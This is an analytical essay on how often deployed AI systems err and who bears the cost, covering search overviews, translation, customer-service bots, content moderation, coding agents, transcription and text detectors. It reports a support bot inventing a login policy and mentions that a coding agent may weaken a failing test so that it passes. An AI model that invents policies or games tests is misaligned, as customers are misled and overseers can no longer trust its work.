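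*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that is not an agent. The soft definition, which requires no intention, partly avoids this objection. But under that definition, indifference to truth seems less damning. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people trust it because somebody has tested it and knows when it fails.

For a publisher, the dispute depends on whether the system is reliable, and Oumi's results partly support both sides. Chandler compares Google's own figure, that Gemini 3 answers 28% of questions wrongly without search, with Oumi's figure of 9% for the overviews. The tests may not match exactly, but search seems to reduce errors. But the newer overviews contained more claims that their sources did not support, which is roughly what the philosophers would have predicted.

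### When the errors become source material

The harm is easier to see where a language has little other text online. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and some have only a handful of active editors. People who don't speak these languages have pasted in machine-translated articles, often meaning to help. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025. The man who ran the Greenlandic edition concluded that hardly any Greenlandic speakers were writing for it and asked for it to be closed.

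Mistakes in such articles can do more damage than the same mistakes in English. Developers train translation systems on Wikipedia, which may be one of the largest collections of text available in a small language. If a system invents a Greenlandic word and somebody publishes it in an article, the next system may learn the word from that article and use it in further translations.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the output of the one before. Quality fell with every round. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

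When models are trained on text written by other models, rare things disappear first. Suppose 1% of texts use a certain word, and a model writes 100 new texts, each with a 1% chance of using it. There is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that none of them will. If that happens, a model trained only on those 100 texts can't learn the word, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the loop is so destructive because each round throws away the original text. In a simplified statistical model, they showed that the error then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If developers instead keep all the earlier text and add each new batch to it, the error never exceeds the first model's error multiplied by

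$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the collection, so its random mistakes shift the next model a tenth as far and add a hundredth as much to the squared error.

This is a good answer to the fear that models will inevitably degrade, and developers do keep their old data. It is less reassuring about errors that are always in the same direction. Suppose every model adds the same small bias to its batch, such as a preference for Danish-sounding words where Greenlandic has its own. By the same reasoning, the total bias after *n* rounds is the first model's bias multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. This sum is only about 2.9 after ten rounds, but it has no upper limit. Keeping the original data also helps only if there is enough of it, and some languages have never had much text online.

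### Disclaimers, ordinary web pages and having no alternative

Publishers answer some of these objections with a disclaimer. Popular Science's *Study* notes that Google's reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". Few people seem to follow such advice. Chandler cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users who saw an AI summary clicked one of its links in 1% of visits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU's report cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

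Blaming careless users for this isn't quite fair, because the same disclaimer appears under right and wrong answers and so can't help anyone decide which ones to check. A user who checked every answer would save no time by reading the overview and, if Oumi is right, would often find that the linked passage didn't show whether the answer was right.

A warning on particular answers would probably work better. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap's group in which people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% of people relied on the answer, and when they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look it up themselves. But such warnings are useful only if the search engine's confidence scores are higher for good answers than for bad ones.

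Defenders of AI Overviews also point out that ordinary web pages contain mistakes. The Decoder applies this point to the Oumi study, which didn't test whether people would have found better answers without the overviews. In an invented example, 1,000 people look up a fact. Without an overview, 800 find the right answer, 60 find a wrong one and 140 give up. With an overview, 910 get the right answer and 90 get a wrong one. The overview produces 110 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so it does more good than harm only if a wrong answer hurts less than about 3.7 times as much as a right one helps.

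That is plausible for a museum's opening date but may not be for a voting deadline, because someone who gives up on the search might phone the election office.

The comparison also leaves out the effect that overviews may have on the web pages they depend on. In an earlier trial, Full Fact put claims it was investigating to several chatbots before and after publishing its articles. Some chatbots that had been wrong before publication gave the right answer afterwards, often citing Full Fact. If readers stop visiting fact-checkers' websites, chatbots may eventually have fewer corrections to find. According to the EBU's report, the Financial Times has lost 25% to 30% of its visits from search.

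The strongest reply is that even imperfect output helps people who would otherwise have no translation or summary. A Peruvian shopper on eBay who reads no English clearly gains from an imperfect Spanish title. She can also look at the photograph and price, and she loses little if she ignores the listing. Someone who asks a browser to translate a foreign news page is in a similar position, because she knows a machine translated it and the original is still there.

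The machine-translated Wikipedia articles have few of these protections. A reader may assume that people who speak her language wrote them, and the text stays online for others to copy. Publishers could keep most of the benefit by translating pages only when a reader asks and clearly labeling the translations, instead of storing them as articles.

A model's translation helps people who have no other, but they are also the least able to notice if it is bad. Whether they gain overall depends on what they would do without it. A rough translation of a museum's website is better than none, but a rough translation of a medicine's dosage instructions may be worse than none if the patient would otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

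## Customer service, content moderation and software agents

When a model answers customers, enforces a platform's rules or operates software, its output affects a particular person or system. It may refuse a refund or close an account, which a shopper can't ignore the way she can ignore a badly translated listing. The harm from an error depends heavily on whether someone notices it and can reverse it.

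### Customer service

A customer types or speaks a question, and the model decides how to answer and sometimes whether to take an action such as issuing a refund. A person gets involved only if the model transfers the conversation or the customer asks for one.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the best-known claims for using language models in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to OpenAI, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna attributed to greater accuracy. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected profit to improve by $40 million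 that year.

These are all Klarna's own figures, and none of them is an error rate. Satisfaction scores and repeat inquiries can both miss mistakes that customers don't notice. A customer who believes the assistant when it wrongly tells her that she can't dispute a charge may rate the chat highly and never write again. Resolution rates usually count the conversations that end without a human agent stepping in, so they can also count a wrong answer as a success if the customer accepts it.

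The profit figure gives a rough idea of how much error Klarna could tolerate. At 2.3 million chats a month, $40 million a year is about $1.45 per chat. If the assistant made one more mistake per hundred chats than human agents, the saving would disappear once the average mistake did $145 of harm. With three more per hundred, it would disappear at about $48. A misquoted opening time does far less harm than that, but a wrong answer about whether somebody owes a debt could easily do more.

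In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, called this a reversal, but it was only partial, because the new workers were meant to replace other people rather than the assistant. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in much as Uber drivers do, and it hoped they would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced human agents. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human, and heise online's *After AI offensive* describes him as still enthusiastic about AI. He blamed the "lower quality" on too much attention to cost, but lower quality could mean wrong answers or merely unhelpful ones, so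 the episode is weak evidence about how often the assistant made mistakes.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them asked customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that there was no such policy and that Sam was a bot. According to eWeek, the bot described the invented rule, "one device per subscription", as a core security feature. The story spread among programmers online, and a wave of them cancelled their subscriptions.

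A single false reply can therefore lose a company far more than one customer's business. Cursor's users were unusually likely to find the error, because many of them had the same problem, needed several machines for work and discussed it in public. A customer whose billing problem affects only her has nobody to compare answers with. The invented policy also explained away a real fault, so anyone who believed it had no reason to report the logouts. A company may not be able to avoid responsibility for such replies either. In 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

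Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work its phone bot was doing. In July 2025, after introducing the bot, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was right, it was only about 44 calls a week for each job. An employee working 37.5 hours a week would have to spend about 50 minutes on each call for the reduction to account for 45 jobs.

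The Finance Sector Union doubted that calls were falling. It gathered information from its members about their workloads and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that in August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and that it still needed the jobs. The bank told Information Age that its decision had been incorrect. The dispute does not establish the bot's error rate, but it suggests that a deployer should ask the staff who take the remaining calls before relying on its own estimate of what a bot has achieved. Such disappointments may be common. Ivanova cites an IBM survey in which only one in four business AI projects had delivered the promised return.

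### How platforms apply their rules automatically

A content moderation system checks posts, advertisements and accounts. It can leave an item alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or pass it to a human reviewer. If the system acts by itself, a person may look at the case only after the user complains.

Platforms have long moderated content with classifiers trained on thousands of posts that people have labelled. The classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and the platform removes the post if that probability is high enough. A platform can instead give a language model its written policy along with the post, and ask which part of the policy, if any, the post breaks. If the policy bans threats but lets people quote a threat to condemn it, the model has to judge which the author is doing. When the platform changes its policy, it can rewrite the instructions instead of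 collecting thousands of new examples. But it should test the new wording on fresh posts, since a small change can alter many decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) gives these for the EU from January to June 2025:

| | Posts and other unpaid content | Accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed or closed | 14.3 million | 43.7 million |
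| Of these, automatically | 12.3 million (86%) | 40.4 million (92%) |
| Complaints from users | 1.49 million | 11.9 million |
| Restored after a complaint | 0.56 million (37% of complaints) | 4.6 million (39% of complaints) |

Most of this automation probably did not involve a language model. Meta's automation figures also include programs that match new posts against material it has already banned, and limits on how fast an account can act, which stop bots. Nearly half of the removed content was spam, and 85% of the closed accounts fell under "account integrity", a category that presumably covers mostly fake ones. Some complaints and restorations concern decisions from earlier periods, so the percentages in the last row are approximate.

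Meta measures accuracy mainly by the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined but differed considerably between languages. Meta acknowledges that this isn't quite an error rate, because some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

On Instagram, the content restored after complaints came to about 3.9% of everything removed. That is the error rate only if everyone with a good case complained and won. If the people who didn't complain had equally good cases, the rate would be about 37%. The true rate is probably between the two, since people are more likely to complain when they are in the right. Meta audits random samples of its automated decisions, and publishing those results would narrow the range considerably.

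The Act requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), the European Commission's standard reporting templates specify accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, along with the method of calculating them. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. To work out recall, a platform also has to check a sample of the posts it left up, because the rule-breaking posts it missed are among them.

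Figures for other platforms suggest that wrong or at least reversible decisions are common among those users contest. In the first two years of the Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The appealed decisions include some made by human moderators. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts, which reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

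The 52% may overstate how often independent reviewers disagreed with a platform's judgement. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the platform never sent the disputed content and the centre ruled for the user on procedural grounds. These decisions don't indicate whether the post broke the rules, but they do show that a right to human review is less useful if the reviewer can't see the evidence.

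### Meta's move to language models

Meta changed both how much content it removes and how it decides what to remove. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* it linked a fall in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". The Danish publication *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Removing less content is an easy way to reduce mistaken removals, but it may also leave more abuse up.

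Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produce each quarter. This rate divides the mistakes by everything posted instead of everything removed, so it can't be compared directly with the 4.1%. If people posted 200 billion items and Meta removed 300 million of them, half by mistake, the rate would be 0.075%. Meta also reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period.

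In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. It promised to do so only once the new systems consistently performed better than its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools use large language models. According to daily.dev's summary of TechCrunch's report, in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams did and reduced error rates by more than 60%. People would still oversee high-risk decisions, such as appeals against account closures.

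Meta also claims that the systems can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. That helps where it has few or no moderators who can read a post. But these are Meta's own results, and even with a 60% lower error rate, total errors would rise if the system made more than 2.5 times as many decisions. Meta has also reduced its number of moderators for the EU, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today, although it is not certain that AI was the reason.

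### When a wrong removal is also an accusation

In 2025 the BBC reported on people whose accounts Meta had closed after wrongly accusing them of child-abuse offences. Someone in this position loses her messages and photographs, and perhaps her customers. Even if she gets the account back, she has spent time accused of a very serious crime.

Even a very accurate system can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones if the offence is rare. Suppose 100 in every million account holders share abusive material, and a system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It flags about 1,000 innocent people, so eleven out of twelve people it flags are innocent. The platform can't simply demand more certainty before it acts, because a missed offender may go on to harm a child.

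Meta already treats child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity more cautiously than spam. On Instagram in the EU, it removed 99.6% of spam automatically, but only 52% of the content it took down in this category. Users filed 30,372 complaints about these removals, and Meta restored 13,940 items. Those figures cover posts, and the report does not separately count accounts closed on the same ground. A wrong flag can also lead to a report outside the platform. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American organisation that collects them. If one in 1,000 was mistaken, that would be over 2,600 in three months.

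Having a person check these decisions before they take effect would not be especially expensive. Meta automatically removed 89,017 items in this category in six months. Checking each one for five minutes would take about 7,400 hours, or roughly eight full-time employees over that period. The work is distressing, and many of the items may be exact copies of known images that nobody needs to see again. Meta could remove those copies immediately and have reviewers check doubtful posts and accounts it is about to close. By the cost formula, a check that costs a few dollars is justified if it has even a small chance of preventing a false accusation of this kind.

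### Why many coding errors are cheap

A software agent receives an instruction and access to a codebase, then decides which files to change and which commands to run. A person may approve each action, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review only the finished change.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to change how its website calculates postage. The agent edits a separate copy of the code, so customers continue to see the old version. It then runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check the code's results. One test checks that postage for a two-kilogram parcel to Spain is $14. If the new code gives $0, the test fails and the agent tries again. If the tests miss a mistake and someone notices it after release, the shop can restore yesterday's version in minutes from its version control system, which stores every earlier state of the code.

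Tests reduce the number of errors that reach customers, and version control shortens the time each error lasts, but neither makes it safe to leave an agent alone with a live website. An agent that can edit the tests may weaken a failing one so that it passes. Restoring yesterday's code doesn't refund overcharged customers or make a leaked password secret again, and deleted orders are lost unless the shop has backed up its data. These safeguards therefore protect best before release, when a mistake has not yet affected anyone.

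### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study cited here of how much people supervise agents. Its main sample contains 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file) from software that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's Claude models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is what a support bot like Cursor's does.

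People were less involved in complex tasks. A human appeared to have some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, people are reviewing less where review would prevent more harm, unless tests catch those mistakes instead.

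Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

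This is plausible, but the data don't show whether a user who doesn't intervene is watching closely and sees no problem, or isn't watching at all. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is a form of escalation, although Anthropic accepts that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

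The study covers only one supplier's models over a few months. Claude rated the calls, which Anthropic's researchers mostly couldn't read for privacy reasons. When they checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But a company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest actions also seem to have been security tests with no real target.

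Counting calls instead of deployments matters even more for the 0.8%. Suppose one agent edits files 500 times in a day and another sends a single email to a customer. Only one of the 501 calls, or 0.2%, is irreversible, but half of the agents have taken an irreversible action. Many deployments could therefore take irreversible actions even if the share of irreversible calls is low.

Newer data suggest that people are giving agents more kinds of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated users' knowledge of the subject and judged whether each session was a verified success, meaning that the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as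 passing tests or saved code. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. Many of the remaining sessions were at least partly successful, but novices were much more likely to give up when something went wrong.

During those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes releasing it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Tests and version control protect this work less well. A 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, its series on how people use Claude, found that the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt, while the same job took 13 rounds of conversation in ordinary chat. Software tests don't catch invented facts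 in an article, so light supervision that is reasonable for code may be much riskier for prose.

These figures also leave out sessions with no person present, which are the clearest cases of unreviewed use. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity, but it has not yet developed a way to measure them.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that these would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Green's evidence on human oversight supports part of it, since people who must approve a long series of actions may stop paying attention. Monitoring is a good substitute for approval only if the person can still stop the agent before it does damage.

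### Noticing an error and undoing it

The same error rate can be tolerable in one of these uses and intolerable in another:

| Error | Who is likely to notice | Who can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot invents a rule | Often nobody, unless customers compare answers | The company, once someone tells it | Whatever the customer did or gave up because of it |
| A platform wrongly closes an account | The user, immediately | Only the platform | Lost time, income and reputation |
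| A platform leaves abuse online | The people who see it | The platform | Harm to everyone who has already seen it |
| An agent writes faulty code, caught before release | A test or the developer | The developer | A few wasted minutes |
| An agent releases faulty code | Customers or staff, sometimes much later | The developer, but only for the code | Wrong charges, lost data or leaked secrets |

Coding errors do little harm before release because the developer who finds one can also reverse it. A user whose account is wrongly closed knows about the error at once but has to persuade the company to reverse it. How much she loses depends on how quickly and carefully the company handles complaints. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours for decisions on users' complaints across Facebook and Instagram, so wrongly removing a holiday photograph may do almost no harm, though the speed doesn't help if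 Meta wrongly rejects the complaint too.

In customer service, a company could often correct a bot's mistake in a minute if it knew about it. The bot can make its mistakes easier to find by linking to the rule it relies on and offering a simple way to reach a person. A shop could also let its bot grant small refunds unreviewed and send every refusal to a clerk. When the bot wrongly grants a refund, the shop loses a known amount and can find the payment in its accounts, but the shop may never find out about a wrongly refused refund, and the customer loses the money.

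## Who bears the errors

When a shop's bot wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the customer's money and also saves the wages of a clerk who would have checked the decision. Critics object that in such cases the deployer saves the cost of review while someone else bears the error, so the errors may be tolerable only to the deployer.

### When the deployer bears only part of the loss

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who chose to incur it. Let *s* be the share of the harm that comes back to the deployer through complaints, refunds and lost business. A deployer that considers only its own costs pays for review when

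$$s\,pdL > c$$

although review benefits people overall whenever *pdL* is greater than *c*. In the earlier example, checking a refund message costs $0.40 and prevents $1.05 of harm. If the shop bears only 30% of that harm, a check saves it about 32 cents, so it drops the review. It gains about eight cents per message, and its customers lose about 74 cents. The shop has a financial reason to keep checking only if it bears more than about 38% of the harm.

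The shop can reasonably answer that its customers accepted this risk if they knew about it, could refuse it without losing much, and got some of the benefit. Someone who asks a browser to translate a foreign news page meets all three conditions. A shopper who clicks "I agree" may benefit from lower prices, but she doesn't know how often the bot is wrong. If she knew and could easily shop elsewhere, the shop would lose business and bear more of the cost itself.

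People who never chose to deal with the system are even less a party to the bargain. If an employer uses software to transcribe job interviews, a candidate may not know about it, and refusing could keep her from getting the job.

### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1% of its users' posts. The rate could be 0.5% for nine-tenths of users and 5.5% for the rest, since

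$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 5.5\% = 1\%$$

If everyone posts equally often, a tenth of the users suffer 55% of the wrongful removals. Assuming errors are independent, the chance of having at least one of 100 posts wrongly removed is 39% for someone in the larger group and 99.7% for someone in the smaller group.

A random audit of 300 posts would include only about 30 from the smaller group, and there is an 18% chance that those 30 would include no mistakes. To measure the gap, the platform has to sample more posts from the smaller group, which requires knowing or guessing who belongs to that group.

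Equal error rates would not resolve every complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints from non-comparative ones. A user makes a comparative complaint when she objects that the platform removes her posts more often than other people's, and a non-comparative one when she objects that it should not have removed a particular post, regardless of how it treats other people's. The platform could resolve the comparative complaint by wrongly removing 5.5% of every user's posts, but the non-comparative complaint would remain.

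### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, writes its transcript piece by piece, as a language model does, and can keep producing text when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 Americans. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a control group.

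The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that contained extra words and differed between the runs. They checked these by hand. Whisper had invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background. Speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per recording, about 12 compared with 16, so Whisper invented text nearly twice as often per word they spoke.

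The researchers classed about 38% of the passages Whisper invented as harmful, because they described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a garbled passage about a "terror knife" and killing a number of people. A reader can usually guess that a misheard word is wrong, but cannot tell from the transcript that a whole sentence was invented.

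Silence seems to explain much of the gap. On average, recordings of speakers with aphasia had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. Once the analysis accounted for pauses and word count, aphasia no longer clearly predicted invented text. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very elderly people and non-native speakers face the same problem, but did not test this.

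These results are out of date. By December 2023, an updated Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused trouble, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Systems from five other companies invented nothing on the same 187, which led the researchers to consider the problem specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favored the other systems, because the researchers had picked recordings on which Whisper had failed.

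Newer systems from other developers also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for about a quarter of a set of noise recordings that should have yielded none. A 2025 study cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% on a different set and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

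These recordings had no speech in them, so the 40% figure does not apply to ordinary transcripts, and the figures don't compare groups of speakers. But if silence still triggers inventions, people who pause a lot are probably still more exposed to them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced inventions on such recordings by over 80%. It treats most inventions in real speech as something reviewers can recognise and filter out, but unreviewed use omits that step.

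Speech recognition software can also fail people by tidying their speech too much. *Artificial intelligence-based speech error detection to differentiate primary progressive aphasia variants* (2026) reports that recognisers such as Whisper often "correct away" the repetitions and pauses that doctors need to diagnose some kinds of dementia. For other groups, recognisers get more words wrong. *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* (2024) measured a word error rate of 24.65% for Whisper on stuttered speech, compared with 12.8% reported for general collections, although the recordings also differed in other ways.

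There is less evidence about dialect and language in current systems. Meta's reversal rates differ between languages, but the differences could reflect who appeals as well as how accurate the system is.

### Essays mistaken for machine writing

In 2023 some teachers began using detectors to check whether students had submitted a chatbot's work. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all the essays, but on average the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated.

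Many of these detectors judge a text by how well a language model could have predicted it. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary. The share flagged fell to 11.77%, which means a student could use ChatGPT to avoid being falsely accused of using it. Simplifying the American essays raised their share to 56.65%.

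The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and wrote about different topics. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the rates don't apply to today's products. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison because it changed the wording of the same essays.

Checking with a second detector would not have helped a student much either. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, with the same average error rate, all seven would have flagged the same three or so essays at most.

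### Rejected everywhere

Suppose ten online marketplaces each use a filter that wrongly rejects 5% of honest sellers. If the filters' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given honest seller is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the marketplaces share a model and use it in the same way, all ten reject the same 5% of honest sellers.

With 100,000 honest sellers, both cases produce 50,000 wrongful rejections. Independent filters spread them over about 40,000 sellers, most of whom lose access to one marketplace and can still use the other nine. The shared model concentrates them on 5,000 sellers, who can't sell anywhere. Losing the last marketplace does far more harm than losing the first, so a marketplace that considers its own rejections in isolation will underestimate the harm they do.

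Real systems fall somewhere in between, since different models often make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far failures fall on the same people:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{every system fails the same person})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

*H* is 1 when failures are independent. Two marketplaces that share the 5% filter have an *H* of 20 (0.05/0.0025), and the seven essay detectors have an *H* of at least 6 on the TOEFL essays.

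To see whether shared components cause this, the researchers trained simple models to predict facts about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records, even though their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, models built on a shared pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

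Speech recognisers also share components. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, which can spread its defects. The defects don't always spread. Distil-Whisper, one of these recognisers, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that failures clustered much more on individuals than on racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss errors that fall on the same few people every time.

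Sharing a model can also hurt the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one person, ranking candidates either with their own staff or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas its own staff would give it a fresh judgement.

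They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof shows only that this can happen, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm still leads to better hires. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) showed that the loss is limited in one kind of hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare. But total welfare can be high even when every firm rejects the same candidate for a bad reason.

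Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that repetition makes such errors wrong. In their view, an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason, such as a dislike of her shoelaces, generally does her no wrong, because employers have no duty to applicants to choose efficiently. But exclusion from most jobs or loans limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification, which a silly reason can't provide.

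They recommend randomness as a remedy. Suppose ten applicants out of 1,000 are qualified, and two models are equally accurate. One overlooks only Juan and the other only Alice. If every firm uses the same model, either Juan or Alice never gets an interview. If each firm picks one of the two models at random, both have a chance, and no firm loses accuracy.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm need not exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate ranked second may be first in line at the next firm, because the person above her has already taken a job. A single system may also make discrimination easier to find and fix. Raghavan had co-written the hiring model with Kleinberg, so he also recognizes that shared algorithms can cause problems.

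The reply works for jobs but is much weaker for the marketplaces, which can accept any number of sellers. Hedden and Raghavan concede that when everyone above a fixed score gets in, separate algorithms admit more people. They treat this as unrealistic for hiring because it assumes extra jobs. Spam filters, account checks and essay detectors have no fixed number of places, so the original worry still applies to them.

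### Many small savings against one serious loss

Suppose dropping review saves a million people 50 cents each, but one of them loses a business worth $200,000 because a platform wrongly closes her account. An aggregative view, such as utilitarianism, adds up everyone's gains and losses. The savings total $500,000, so this view favours dropping review. It can give her loss extra weight because she is ruined, but enough small savings will still outweigh that loss.

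The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object only on their own behalf, so her $200,000 is compared with each person's saving of 50 cents, not with the total. In Scanlon's best-known example, heavy equipment has fallen on a man's arm in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should interrupt it, however many people are watching.

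This reasoning would forbid too much if applied to every risk. In a country with enough delivery vans, one will eventually kill somebody, but few people think deliveries must therefore stop. A contractualist can respond by comparing people's prospects beforehand instead of their losses afterwards. Each of the million users could reasonably accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200,000, an expected loss of 20 cents, in return for 50 cents.

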